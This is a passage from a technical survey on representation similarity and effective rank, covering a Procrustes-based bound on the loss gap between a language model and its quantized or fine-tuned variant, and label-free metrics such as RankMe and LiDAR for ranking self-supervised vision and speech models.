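where $\Omega_W$ is the Procrustes similarity. This is the law of cosines for a triangle with sides $\rho_T$ and $\rho_P$, and $\Omega_W$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The scale term is positive when the variant's features are longer or shorter overall, and the shape term when they point in different directions.

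The split is an exact equality only when $W$ is a rotation or reflection. A general linear map could stretch the variant's features to fit the reference, which would hide changes of scale and shape. Lin and Sun restrict $W$ for this reason. They do not assume that one set of features is a rotated copy of the other, so the bound still holds when the fit is poor, though it is higher.

### The difference between the heads

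The scores of the hybrid and the variant differ by $z_P \Delta H$, where $\Delta H = W H_T - H_P$. The loss changes by at most $\sqrt{2}$ nats per unit of distance the scores move, and it approaches this rate when the model puts almost all its probability on one wrong token. The root-mean-square length of $z_P \Delta H$ over the sample is $\lVert \Sigma_P^{1/2} \Delta H \rVert_F$, where $\Sigma_P = Z_P^\top Z_P / n$ is the uncentered covariance of the variant's features. This term is zero if the two heads differ only along directions orthogonal to every feature vector in the sample.

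Putting the pieces together gives Lin and Sun's theorem:

$$|\mathcal{R}_T - \mathcal{R}_P| \le K_{\text{feat}} \sqrt{\text{scale} + \text{shape}} + \sqrt{2}\, \lVert \Sigma_P^{1/2} \Delta H \rVert_F,$$

where scale and shape are the two parts of the squared distance above. The first half of the sum is the feature term, and the second half is the head term.

The inequality needs no statistical assumptions for average losses on a fixed sample. All 360 combinations of model, variant and benchmark that Lin and Sun measured satisfy it, which is mainly a check on their software. Extending it to the whole distribution requires independently drawn sequences and an upper bound $b$ on the change in loss on any one sequence. The upper limit then rises by $b\sqrt{2\ln(2/q)/N}$ for $N$ sequences and holds with probability at least $1 - q$. With 512 sequences and 95% confidence, the increase is $0.12b$.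 Nobody can observe $b$ directly, so in practice the theorem applies only to the sample.

### With or without a rotation

Lin and Sun usually use no rotation ($W = I$), which suits quantization and LoRA. Both methods start from the reference model's weights, so the variant's features keep the reference's order and orientation, apart from any damage. With $W = I$ and an unchanged head, the head term is zero.

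The alternative is the rotation that brings the two feature matrices closest together. When the singular value decomposition of $Z_T^\top Z_P$ is $U S V^\top$, that rotation is $W = V U^\top$. It gives the smallest feature term, but it usually makes the head term positive even for identical heads, because $W H_T$ differs from $H_T$. No closed formula exists for the rotation that minimizes the sum of both terms.

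The coordinate swap from the previous section shows the trade-off. The two-class head has columns (4, 0) and (0, 4), so $K_{\text{feat}} = 4\sqrt{2}$. The features have length 1 before and after the swap, so the scale term is zero. Without a rotation, $\Omega$ is 0, the shape term is 2, and the feature term is $4\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 8$. The head term is zero because the head has not changed. The best rotation undoes the swap and reduces the feature term to zero. But $W H_T$ is then the head with its rows swapped, while the variant still has the original head, so the head term is 8. The bound is 8 nats in both cases, and the true gap is 4.

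The same calculation for some other small changes to this classifier gives the following values. Effective rank is on singular values.

| Change | Effective rank | Risk gap | Bound, no rotation | Bound, best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the coordinates, keep the head | 2 → 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Swap the coordinates and the head's rows | 2 → 2 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Halve every feature, keep the head | 2 → 2 | 0.109 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
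| Add a coordinate that the head ignores | 2 → 2.96 | 0 | 5.66 | 5.66 |

If the head's rows swap along with the features, the model's output stays the same. The bound is then exactly zero with the best rotation, but it reaches 16 without a rotation because it includes the swap twice. So it is better to use the best rotation when two models have learned their features and heads separately, and no rotation when one model is a lightly edited copy of the other.

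Neither choice fixes the problem in the last row, where the bound is 5.66 nats even though the new coordinate has no effect on the output. This happens because the feature term depends only on how far the features move, not on whether the head uses that direction. The head term avoids this problem because it weights the difference between the heads by the features' covariance. A feature term that weighted each movement by the head would be zero here.

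The best rotation also depends on the sample. With a single token, some rotation always aligns the variant's feature vector with the reference's, so the shape term is zero however badly the features have changed. With more tokens the effect shrinks, but the measured distance is still too small on average. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) that no unbiased estimator exists for the squared Procrustes distance or for CKA. Without a rotation, the mean squared distance is an ordinary average over tokens and does not have this bias.

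Someone could actually build the hybrid with the best rotation, by inserting $W$ between the variant's features and the old head. In the swap example, this would bring the loss back to 0.018. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) use this kind of repair in *When Embedding Models Meet*, on models that represent films as vectors and that a company might retrain every month. Each retraining leaves the vectors in a new orientation, so a search that compares new vectors with old ones fails to find similar films. The search recovered more of the right films with the best rotation than with any other alignment method they tried. Genre classifiers fitted to the old vectors also worked better on the new ones after a rotation than after an unrestricted linear map.

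### What the bound takes from the spectrum

Effective rank does not appear in the bound. The feature term uses each model's spectrum only through $\rho$, whose square is the sum of the squared singular values divided by $n$. Rescaling all the singular values by the same factor changes $\rho$ but not effective rank. The head term uses the full covariance matrix of the variant's features, including the directions, which a spectrum leaves out.

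A change in effective rank still guarantees that the bound is positive. By von Neumann's trace inequality, the Procrustes similarity under the best rotation can't exceed the cosine between the two lists of singular values. If effective rank changes, the two lists are not proportional, so this cosine is below 1 and the shape term is positive. The risk gap itself may be zero, as in the example of the ignored coordinate. If effective rank is unchanged, we can't infer anything about the bound or the gap, as the swap example shows.

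### A two-bit version of Llama on MMLU

The most damaged Llama variant in Lin and Sun's MMLU results uses Q2_K, the GGUF format with about two bits per weight. The root-mean-square feature length is 138.95 for the original and 143.86 for the variant, and their similarity without rotation is 0.7751. The two parts of the squared distance are then

$$\text{scale} = (143.86 - 138.95)^2 \approx 24,$$

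$$\text{shape} = 2 \times 138.95 \times 143.86 \times (1 - 0.7751) \approx 8{,}990.$$

They add up to about 9,015, whose square root is 95. The feature vectors have therefore moved by about two thirds of their original length. Multiplying 95 by the constant 2.61 gives a feature term of about 248 nats. Almost all of this comes from shape, since leaving the scale part out of the sum would lower the term by less than one nat.

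The quantized head adds 19.6 nats, which brings the bound to the 267.7 nats given earlier. The measured gap is 0.366 nats. A model that gave all 128,256 tokens the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 128{,}256 = 11.8$ nats, so the bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee. With the routine constant of 133.8 in place of 2.61, the feature term would have been about 12,700 nats.

### Why the bound is so loose

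In the swap example, the bound is too high by a factor of two, entirely because of the Lipschitz constant. As the features move in a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the correct class's score falls by 8 points relative to the wrong class's. The loss rises by $1 - p_y$ nats per point, a rate that increases from 0.018 to 0.982 and averages one half. The loss therefore rises by 4 nats, but the bound is 8 because the proof uses the maximum rate of 1 throughout.

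The maximum rate overstates the actual rate by much more in a language model. Lin and Sun point out that the gradient is close to zero for tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly. For small movements, if the correct token has a probability of 0.99, the loss changes at no more than 1% of the maximum rate.

The constant also assumes that the features move straight along the line between the two most distant token embeddings. In a space of 4096 dimensions, the component of a random movement along any given line is typically 1/64 of the movement's length. If the Q2_K features had moved 95 units in random directions, the scores of those two tokens would typically have shifted relative to each other by about 4, compared with 248 in the worst case. Quantization error is not purely random, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how much the worst-case assumption adds.

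Lin and Sun's other explanation is that loss changes with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a variant's loss rises by 2 nats on half the tokens and falls by 1.9 on the rest. The risk gap is 0.05 nats, but the proof bounds the average absolute change, which is 1.95. Cancellation also helps explain why the bound is loosest for the mildest changes. If the loss changes proportional to the features' movement average to zero, the remaining gap is proportional to the square of the movement, so halving the movement halves the feature term but cuts the gap to a quarter. Converting Llama's weights from one 16-bit format to another gives a bound of 6.1 nats and a gap of 0.0017. The bound is 44 times smaller than for Q2_K, and the gap is more than 200 times smaller.

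The bound can rank variants well even if it is far too high, and a fairly tight bound doesn't guarantee a good ranking. For example, bounds of 2 and 1.6 nats on gaps of 1 and 1.5 nats would put the two variants in the wrong order. For variants of one model on one benchmark, $K_{\text{feat}}$ and $\rho_T$ are constant, so the feature term orders the variants by how far their features have moved. This ranking is good if the gap tends to rise with that distance, which Lin and Sun find it usually does.

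The constants matter when comparing variants of different models, because the same similarity score can allow very different changes in loss. With no change in scale and no damage to the head, a Procrustes similarity of 0.99 on MMLU gives a bound of about 51 nats for Llama-3.1-8B, 163 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 26 for Ministral-3-8B. These bounds differ because the models differ in feature length and in the spread of their token embeddings.

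### Shape distances and refitted readouts

The distance inside the feature term is older than PRISM. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, define a family of distances of the form

$$d(Z_T, Z_P) = \min_{W \in G} \lVert Z_T - Z_P W \rVert_F,$$

where $G$ is a group of rotations and reflections. If $G$ contains all of them, $d$ is the Procrustes distance. If it contains only reorderings of the features, $d$ requires individual features to match one to one. Williams and colleagues usually subtract the column means first. Lin and Sun keep the means, since a shift in the average feature vector can change the head's scores.

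Williams and colleagues wanted to compare large collections of separately trained networks, including a database of 432,000 image-network designs. The order of the features in such networks is arbitrary, so they reject the plain distance with no rotation, though that version suits a quantized copy. They also prove that each $d$ obeys the triangle inequality. So if a developer fine-tunes a model and then quantizes the result, the total distance from the original is at most the sum of the distances for the two steps. CKA does not guarantee this. Their framework does not involve a loss. Lin and Sun add the split into scale and shape and the step from distance to risk.

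Before them, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) connected shape distances to what a linear readout can recover, in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They fit the best penalized linear readout to each of two networks separately, using the same random target, which assigns one number to each input. They then measure how much the two readouts' outputs agree, averaged over many uncorrelated targets. With a penalty on the squared weights alone, the normalized average agreement is exactly linear CKA. With a penalty on the size of the output instead, it is the mean squared canonical correlation, a close relative of SVCCA.

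For the Procrustes distance, Harvey and colleagues prove a pair of inequalities. Let $D^2$ be the average squared distance between the two readouts' outputs. Let $P$ be the Procrustes distance between the two sets of features after centring and a normalization that depends on the penalty. For features scaled to a total squared size of 1, the result is

$$\frac{P^4}{R} \le D^2 \le \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R}.$$

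Here $R$ is a participation ratio computed from the difference between two tables, one for each network, that hold the dot products of the normalized features for every pair of inputs. $R$ is at least 2, so a small Procrustes distance always means that the readouts agree closely. Two networks can also support nearly the same readouts on average when the Procrustes distance is large, provided their differences are spread over many directions, which makes $R$ large. At $P^2 = 1$, $D^2$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 if $R$ is 2, but between 0.02 and 0.06 if $R$ is 50.

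Maystre and colleagues prove a related bound based on dot products. If the dot products between feature vectors differ between two models by a root mean square of $\epsilon$, the best rotation leaves a mean squared distance of at most $\sqrt{2d}\,\epsilon$. The bound can't be improved in general, but it is weak in high dimensions. With $d = 4096$ features, vectors of length 1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it allows a mean squared distance of 0.91, almost as large as the vectors' squared length. Highly similar dot products therefore give little assurance that the feature term is small.

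Harvey and colleagues compare the best readout for each network, not the head that the variant has. In the example with swapped coordinates, the Procrustes distance is zero and the refitted readouts agree perfectly, yet the deployed model's loss is 4 nats higher. Their theorem also covers linear regression rather than classification with cross-entropy. It averages over targets with no structure, so it does not bound the loss on any particular task.

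## Ranking pretrained models by effective rank without labels

A bound like PRISM needs a reference model, but someone choosing among thirty separately trained image networks has none, and may have no labelled images either. Researchers first used effective rank as a predictor of performance to address this problem.

These networks learn from unlabelled data through self-supervised learning. In a common version, the network receives two altered copies of an image, such as different crops, and is trained to give them similar features. Giving every image the same features would satisfy this goal perfectly, so each training method also includes some way to keep the features of different images distinct. This often works only partly, leaving most of the variance in a few directions. This problem is called rank collapse, and it is hard to detect from the training loss.

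Studies usually check these rankings against the accuracy of a new linear readout fitted to labelled images. Most of the studies below compare effective rank with that accuracy across many separately trained networks, so they can show that the two are associated. They can't show what happens to one deployed model when someone quantizes it or its inputs change, because they don't alter a finished model or use its original head.

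### Choosing networks by their spectral exponent

Agrawal and colleagues also used real networks to test their case for an exponent near 1. They took nine networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted readouts to several layers of each. On STL10, a smaller set of object photographs, they report a correlation of −0.922 between exponent and accuracy for layers with exponents above 1, and the same figure for layers with exponents below 1. The first figure fits their theory, but the second would mean that accuracy falls as the exponent rises towards 1, so it may be a misprint. A bigger problem is that each data point is a layer, and deeper layers had both higher accuracy and exponents closer to 1, so depth alone could produce a strong correlation.

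Their other test is closer to the practical problem. They trained networks with the Barlow Twins method, varying the learning rate, the size of one component and the penalty on correlated features. The exponent tracked test accuracy even where the training loss no longer separated good networks from bad ones. Computing it took about 4 minutes on ImageNet, compared with 58 for fitting a readout. But the selection procedure they propose still uses labels. It discards networks whose exponents fall outside a range, fits readouts to the rest, and adjusts the range according to the results.

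### RankMe

To test RankMe, their version of effective rank, Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50 networks with five self-supervised methods: SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of VICReg, and DINO. They varied the learning rate, the weight decay and the settings of each method's loss. These methods apply the loss to the output of a projector, a small network that researchers add on top of the main network (the encoder) and discard after training. Garrido and colleagues computed effective rank from the projector's output on 25,600 images, then measured the accuracy of readouts fitted to the encoder's output on 11 datasets.

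The paper's scatter plots show accuracy rising with rank within each method, most clearly for DINO. There is no clear trend on EuroSAT's satellite images, because all the networks do about equally well on them. The paper's Pearson correlations of 0.99 and above are between a network's rank on ImageNet and its rank on another dataset, and between effective rank and a count of singular values above a threshold, not between rank and accuracy.

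The strongest evidence for RankMe is a selection test. In nine sweeps, each over one setting, Garrido and colleagues compared the network with the highest rank to the one with the best labelled validation accuracy. RankMe's choices were on average 0.4 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet, and 1.4 points less at worst. Networks chosen by spectral exponent were 6.5 points less accurate on average. More than half of that gap comes from a single 36-point loss, which looks like an error, since the same network performs normally on the ten other datasets. Without it, the average is 2.8 points. The spectral exponent's poor choices show that the sweeps contained much worse networks for RankMe to avoid.

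Results were more mixed on datasets other than ImageNet. In one VICReg sweep, the network chosen with RankMe reached 51.1% accuracy on a dataset of car models, against 55.7% for the one chosen with labels. RankMe did well in some tests that retrained the whole network. For object detection, the network chosen with it matched the best in a VICReg sweep. But with labels for only 1% of ImageNet, the network it selected from a SimCLR sweep reached 30.9%, against 34.6% for the best.

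Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same training method, because accuracy also depends on things other than rank. They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. They base the claim that it is necessary on the fact that a linear readout's predictions can't have a higher rank than its features, apart from one extra dimension for a constant. Least-squares regression therefore fits 1,000 class labels poorly if the features span only 50 dimensions. Classification can work with far fewer dimensions, since two features are enough to separate any number of classes if the classes sit at different points on a circle.

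### LiDAR and variance that carries no information

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2024) objected in *LiDAR* that training can raise effective rank without adding anything useful. Self-supervised methods often reward a network for spreading out its features, which it can do with arbitrary variation. A random network can also have a high effective rank.

Their alternative treats each image as a class of its own and creates many altered copies of it. Let $\Sigma_b$ be the covariance of the average features of different images, and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance among altered copies of the same image, plus a small constant. LiDAR is the effective rank, on eigenvalues, of

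$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_b\, \Sigma_w^{-1/2}.$$

Suppose images vary along two directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Altered copies of one image vary by 0.01 along the first direction and by 1 along the second. The ordinary effective rank is 2. LiDAR divides the variance between images by the variance within them, which gives 100 and 1, and the effective rank of those two values is 1.06. The second direction adds little to this rank because altered copies of one image vary along it as much as different images do.

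Thilak and colleagues compared the measures on ImageNet using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of networks that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.5 means the two rankings agree on 75% of pairs. I-JEPA and data2vec, in the table below, train a network to predict the features of hidden parts of its input.

| Training method | RankMe | RankMe on altered images | LiDAR |
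|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, all settings chosen at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, after 100 epochs | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR was usually better than RankMe, although part of the gain came just from using altered images. In the first row, that change accounts for 0.17 of the 0.24 improvement. In the second row, RankMe on altered images beat LiDAR.

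A high tau doesn't guarantee a good choice. With random I-JEPA settings, RankMe ordered about 92% of pairs correctly, but its top-ranked network was 53.4% accurate, while the best reached 69.0%. LiDAR's choice reached 61.2% or 66.9%, depending on which of I-JEPA's two encoder copies supplied the features. A measure can also choose well but order networks poorly. RankMe chose well in Garrido and colleagues' VICReg sweeps, yet it ordered the VICReg networks here only slightly better than chance.

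For VICReg, LiDAR works on the encoder's features but can correlate negatively with accuracy when computed on the projector's high-dimensional output. LiDAR scores are also hard to compare between training methods, because different methods alter images differently.

### Speech models

A speech network produces a sequence of feature vectors for each recording, so computing rank requires choosing what a row of the feature matrix represents. Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank*, summed the vectors over time to get one row per recording. They trained HuBERT, a speech network, with nine combinations of settings and saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps. They computed rank from 10,000 recordings and compared it with performance on four tasks: two versions of phoneme recognition, keyword spotting and speaker identification.

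Kendall's tau was between 0.34 and 0.75 within a single layer, and between 0.29 and 0.49 when four layers were pooled. These correlations probably overstate how well rank could be used to choose between nine finished networks, because they reflect progress during training as well as differences between settings. Rank rose steadily with the number of steps, and performance normally improves with training too.

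In *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by comparing 30 networks at the same training step. They also tried a matrix with one row for every time step, without summing. The table gives Pearson correlations between rank and error rate for frozen networks. A negative correlation is the hoped-for result because it means higher rank goes with fewer errors.

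| Task | Rows | After 50,000 steps | After 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speech recognition | Time steps | −0.93 | −0.63 |
| English speech recognition | Recordings | −0.75 | −0.74 |
| Basque speech recognition | Time steps | −0.89 | 0.00 |
| Speaker verification | Time steps | 0.16 | 0.58 |

Rank predicted performance well on the English task, which used the same kind of recordings as pretraining. Rank after 50,000 steps had a correlation of −0.90 with the error rate after 200,000 steps. A small labelled test at 50,000 steps did slightly better, at 0.95. On Basque, rank no longer correlated with error rate by the end of training. Whetten and colleagues point out that the final Basque error rates differed by only 2.8 points, which left little to predict. Most of the networks also scored close together on speaker verification, but the correlation there had the wrong sign.

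### A test on 260 vision models

In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) tested effective rank (RankMe) on 260 pretrained vision models, most of them trained with labels. Its Spearman correlation with readout accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 across six datasets. The correlation was usually much higher within a single family of architectures, and was statistically significant in 23 of 24 such cases.

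The results for self-supervised models are less encouraging, even though RankMe was designed for them. Among the 32 such models, the correlation was significant on only two of the six datasets, and it was −0.18 on a set of flower photographs. This doesn't directly test Garrido and colleagues' claim, because it pools several training methods and uses the encoder's output. But someone choosing a model to download is in a similar situation, since public releases rarely include the projector.

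Part of the success within families may come from width. A network with more features has room for a higher effective rank, and wider networks are often larger and more accurate in general. If eigenvalues are proportional to $1/i$, effective rank on singular values is about 787 for 1,000 features and 1,551 for 2,000, although the exponent is the same. Arputharaj and colleagues also tested RankMe after dividing it by the number of features:

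| Models | CIFAR-100, RankMe | CIFAR-100, divided by width | EuroSAT, RankMe | EuroSAT, divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.42 | −0.55 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| RegNet | 0.90 | −0.54 | 0.80 | −0.83 |
| ResNet | 0.84 | −0.42 | 0.55 | −0.77 |
| Vision transformers | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| Self-supervised | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

Dividing the score by width turns a strong positive correlation for RegNets into a strong negative one, which suggests that the original score partly measured size. But the division does not help consistently. For self-supervised models, it improves the correlation on CIFAR-100 and removes it on EuroSAT.

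The spectral exponent did worse, and Arputharaj and colleagues dropped it from their later analyses because the estimate depended too much on which eigenvalues they fitted. Among models with exponents below 1, accuracy fell as the exponent rose towards 1 on three datasets, with correlations of −0.32 to −0.54. Garrido and colleagues had also found no improvement in accuracy as the exponent approached 1.

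Stable rank and intrinsic dimension look more promising. Stable rank correlated with accuracy on all six datasets for self-supervised models, at 0.37 to 0.89, but on only three for models trained with labels. Intrinsic dimension, which uses nearest-neighbour distances to estimate how many coordinates are needed to describe the features locally, was the most consistent measure overall. Lower values went with higher accuracy on all six datasets, but this relationship did not hold for ResNets on four of them.

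Smaller studies from 2026 gave mixed results. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) covers 30 versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The rank of the image features and the accuracy of refitted readouts both rose with the size of the text half of the model. But as the title indicates, a bigger text half can lower zero-shot accuracy, where the model classifies images by comparing them with written labels, without a fitted readout. A higher rank may therefore accompany better features for a new readout but worse zero-shot performance. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026), the order of four encoders by effective rank did not match their order by accuracy at detecting disease. Those encoders had different training objectives, so Garrido and colleagues would not have recommended comparing them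 this way.

### When two scores are comparable

Measured effective rank can't exceed the number of rows or columns in the feature matrix, and a small sample lowers it even when it is below that limit. Suppose a network has 2,048 independent Gaussian features of equal variance, so the true value is 2,048. Let $m$ be the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of features, and $M$ the larger. For large matrices, the effective rank computed from eigenvalues is about $m\,e^{-m/(2M)}$, and the participation ratio is about $mM/(m+M)$.

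| Inputs | Highest possible value | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 783 | 672 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,242 | 1,024 |
| 10,000 | 2,048 | 1,849 | 1,700 |
| 25,600 | 2,048 | 1,968 | 1,896 |

Measuring one copy of this network on 1,000 inputs and another on 25,600 would make the second appear to have two and a half times the rank of the first. The error is smaller when the rank is computed from singular values, and when the spectrum has fewer strong directions. Garrido and colleagues found that, with 2,048 features, 10,000 images gave more than 95% of the final RankMe value.

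The number of features can be ambiguous when a model has a projector. For networks trained on a dataset of plants and animals, Garrido and colleagues used a projector with 8,192 outputs on an encoder with 2,048. Some ranks exceeded 2,048, which is possible because the projector is nonlinear. They counted these as 2,048, arguing that the projector cannot add dimensions that the encoder lacks.

Centring can matter even more than sample size. Suppose the features vary equally along 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean lies 50 units from the origin in another direction. Effective rank is 100 if the mean is subtracted. Otherwise, the mean adds a singular value 50 times larger than the others, and effective rank falls to 41 when computed from singular values and to 1.4 when computed from eigenvalues. RankMe's definition does not subtract the mean, so a shift in the mean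 can change the score even if the variation around it stays the same.

A single feature that varies 50 times as much as the rest has the same effect, and centring doesn't remove it. Rescaling every feature to equal variance would remove it but would also change the spectrum that the other measures describe. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026), RankMe rose in all 13 training runs in which the encoder had become worse, and still rose in 11 of them after centring.

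The choice of layer can also change the result. In those 13 runs, the rank of the projector's output stayed near its maximum while the encoder's rank rose. Aldeneh and colleagues found that HuBERT's third layer was better at speaker identification than its sixth and ninth, although both of those had higher ranks. The order of the training settings by rank also changed from layer to layer, so which of the nine networks has the highest rank can depend on the layer measured.

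## Controlled training runs that vary effective rank

Comparisons of finished networks, such as the RankMe studies, don't show what made the networks differ. Researchers can learn more by training new models and changing one setting at a time. Kulkarni and colleagues did this with 108 small language models built like OLMo, an openly released model family. Their main measure is the effective rank of the prediction head's weights, as a percentage of its maximum. They also report the effective rank of the final-layer features, mainly in an appendix.

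The models have 4, 8, 16, 28, 40 or 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and between 64 and 768 features. All have six layers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, and all learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each size went through five sweeps:

| Setting | Values | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in sequences | 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 | 8 billion |
| Weight decay | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 | 8 billion |
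| Learning rate | 0.1, 1 and 10 times the recommended rate | 8 billion |
| Final learning rate | 0, 1% or 10% of the peak | 8 billion |
| Amount of data | Batch size rises from 32 to 512 with the data | 8, 32, 64, 128 billion |

The paper's main text gives the learning-rate multipliers as 0.1, 10 and 100. All five sweeps include the same baseline setting, so only 14 of the 18 settings per size are distinct. Unless Kulkarni and colleagues retrained the baseline for each sweep, they have 84 distinct models. The last sweep changes both run length and batch size, because longer runs used larger batches to limit training steps.

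The rank varied in these runs as a side effect of the settings. Nobody set it directly, so Kulkarni and colleagues call their results observational.

### Loss on familiar and unfamiliar text

On a sample of the Pile, the Spearman correlation between head rank and loss is −0.70, so higher rank goes with lower loss. But part of the correlation comes from model size. For example, a 4-million-parameter model had a head rank of 49% and a loss of 6.68 nats, while a 75-million-parameter model had a head rank of 85% and a loss of 4.62 nats.

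Kulkarni and colleagues adjusted for this in several ways. One adjustment removes the part of the loss explained by a linear fit on model size and training tokens. The strictest adjustment, a partial correlation, also controls for the training hyperparameters. All the raw correlations below are statistically significant, and an asterisk marks each adjusted correlation that is also significant.

| Loss measured | Raw | Adjusted for size and tokens | Adjusted for all settings |
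|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | −0.70 | −0.21* | −0.13 |
| Program code | −0.67 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| Pile, after quantization | −0.69 | −0.23* | −0.21* |
| Program code, after quantization | −0.66 | −0.07 | −0.22* |
| Python, after fine-tuning on Python | −0.63 | 0.04 | not given |
| Maths, after fine-tuning on maths | −0.64 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| Pile, after fine-tuning on Python | −0.59 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Pile, after fine-tuning on maths | −0.63 | −0.03 | −0.18 |

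The exact size of the adjusted correlations is uncertain. For loss on the Pile, another table in the paper gives −0.26 instead of −0.13. A third adjustment uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts loss from model size and training tokens, and leaves the correlation at −0.72. Kulkarni and colleagues take this to mean that head rank captures something beyond size and data. But a linear fit on the same two quantities removes most of the correlation, so the correlation that remains under the scaling law may only mean that the law fitted these models poorly.

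Head rank did not improve predictions of loss based on model size, compute and training tokens, which are already known. In cross-validation, adding head rank lowered the explained share of variance by 0.003.

Models with nearly the same loss could have very different head ranks. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5 nats, head rank varied from 40% to 80%. Among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss of about 6.5, it varied from 10% to 80%. The worst models were trained with high learning rates that fell only to 10% of the peak by the end of training, and they were not the most collapsed.

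The out-of-distribution test used code in 100 programming languages. Loss on code rose almost linearly with loss on the Pile, regardless of head rank. Loss on ordinary text should therefore predict a model's loss on code better than head rank does.

### Quantization as a partial success

Head rank did best at predicting loss after quantization with GPTQ. Among the 4-million-parameter models, loss after quantization rose almost steadily as head rank fell. The 28-million-parameter models followed the same pattern with a few outliers. At 75 million parameters, the relation was inconsistent among models with high head ranks, and loss after quantization mostly followed loss before quantization.

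The clearest cases are the 4-million-parameter models with a weight decay of 0.01. Their loss was good until quantization made it much worse, but the weakness was already visible in their extremely low head ranks.

The correlations are weaker evidence than these cases. They use the loss after quantization, not the increase in loss, so a model that was already poor counts as badly damaged. That probably explains why the raw correlation for the Pile is almost the same before and after quantization. Kulkarni and colleagues write in their appendix that the least affected models tended to have lower head ranks, which is hard to reconcile with their main text.

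The collapsed models may also be fragile for a reason other than low head rank. Weight decay acts on every layer, so weak decay could leave large weights throughout the network that are hard to round accurately. In that case, low head rank would still be a useful warning sign, but raising the rank would not protect the model.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned every model on Python code and, separately, on web pages about mathematics. The best results tended to come from models with high head ranks, but many other models with equal or higher ranks did much worse. The correlation disappears after adjusting for model size and training tokens. Loss before fine-tuning was not a reliable predictor either.

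To measure forgetting, they tested the fine-tuned models on the Pile again. The models ended with similar losses whatever their original head rank. High-rank models appeared to forget slightly more, but this depends on whether forgetting is measured by the rise in loss or by the final loss. For example, if two models start at 5 and 5.5 nats and both end at 6, the first model's loss has risen twice as much. Loss tended to rise more in the models that had started with a lower loss.

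Models with weak weight decay, which had the most collapsed heads, tended to have the lowest loss on the Pile after fine-tuning. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a low-rank head keeps the most representative parts of the original data, though they did not test this. Among the smallest models, quantization did the most damage to those with the same weak weight decay. A model with a low-rank head can therefore hold up well under fine-tuning but poorly under quantization.

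### Results for final-layer features

For the features, Kulkarni and colleagues used one row per text, taken from its last token. Higher feature rank goes with higher loss, the opposite of the pattern for the head. The raw correlations range from 0.73 to 0.91 across the eight tests in the table. Size explains nearly all of the relationship, since adjusting for size and training tokens brings every correlation to between −0.16 and 0.

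Feature rank also varied much less than head rank. It hardly changed with batch size, but it rose under strong weight decay and fell when the final learning rate was higher.

Fine-tuning is a possible exception. With all settings controlled, higher feature rank correlated with lower loss after fine-tuning on mathematics (−0.31). For Python, the paper instead reports a regression coefficient, which is also significant and negative. Adding feature rank to size, compute and tokens as predictors raised the share of variance explained by 7 percentage points for Python and 3 for mathematics. Kulkarni and colleagues say the Python result doesn't generalize to mathematics, but their results have the same sign for both. Two datasets are too few to rely on, though feature rank added more here than any other geometric measure in the study.

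### Batch size and weight decay as confounders

If batch size affects both head rank and loss, the two can correlate even if neither influences the other. Even within a single model size, the raw correlation between head rank and loss on the Pile is between −0.61 and −0.71. After controlling for the training settings, the correlation is between −0.26 and 0.02 at every size except 75 million parameters, where it is −0.48.

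Small batches gave low head ranks. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common tokens dominate the gradients in a small batch and repeatedly push the head's vectors in similar directions. Rare tokens do little to counter this because their gradients are sparse and inconsistent. A larger batch averages over more tokens and reduces the imbalance.

As batch size increased, head rank kept rising, but loss fell and then rose. Kulkarni and colleagues think that too much averaging may hide finer patterns in the data, and that retuning the learning rate might remove the rise in loss.

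Some of the effect may come from the number of updates. With 8 billion tokens and sequences of 2,048 tokens, a batch size of 32 allows about 122,000 updates, while a batch size of 512 allows only 7,600. A random Gaussian matrix with 50,304 rows and 64 columns has singular values within about 4% of their average, so its effective rank is close to 100%. If the head starts like this, fewer updates could leave it with both a high effective rank and a high loss. Kulkarni and colleagues compare the heads from very large batches to random ones.

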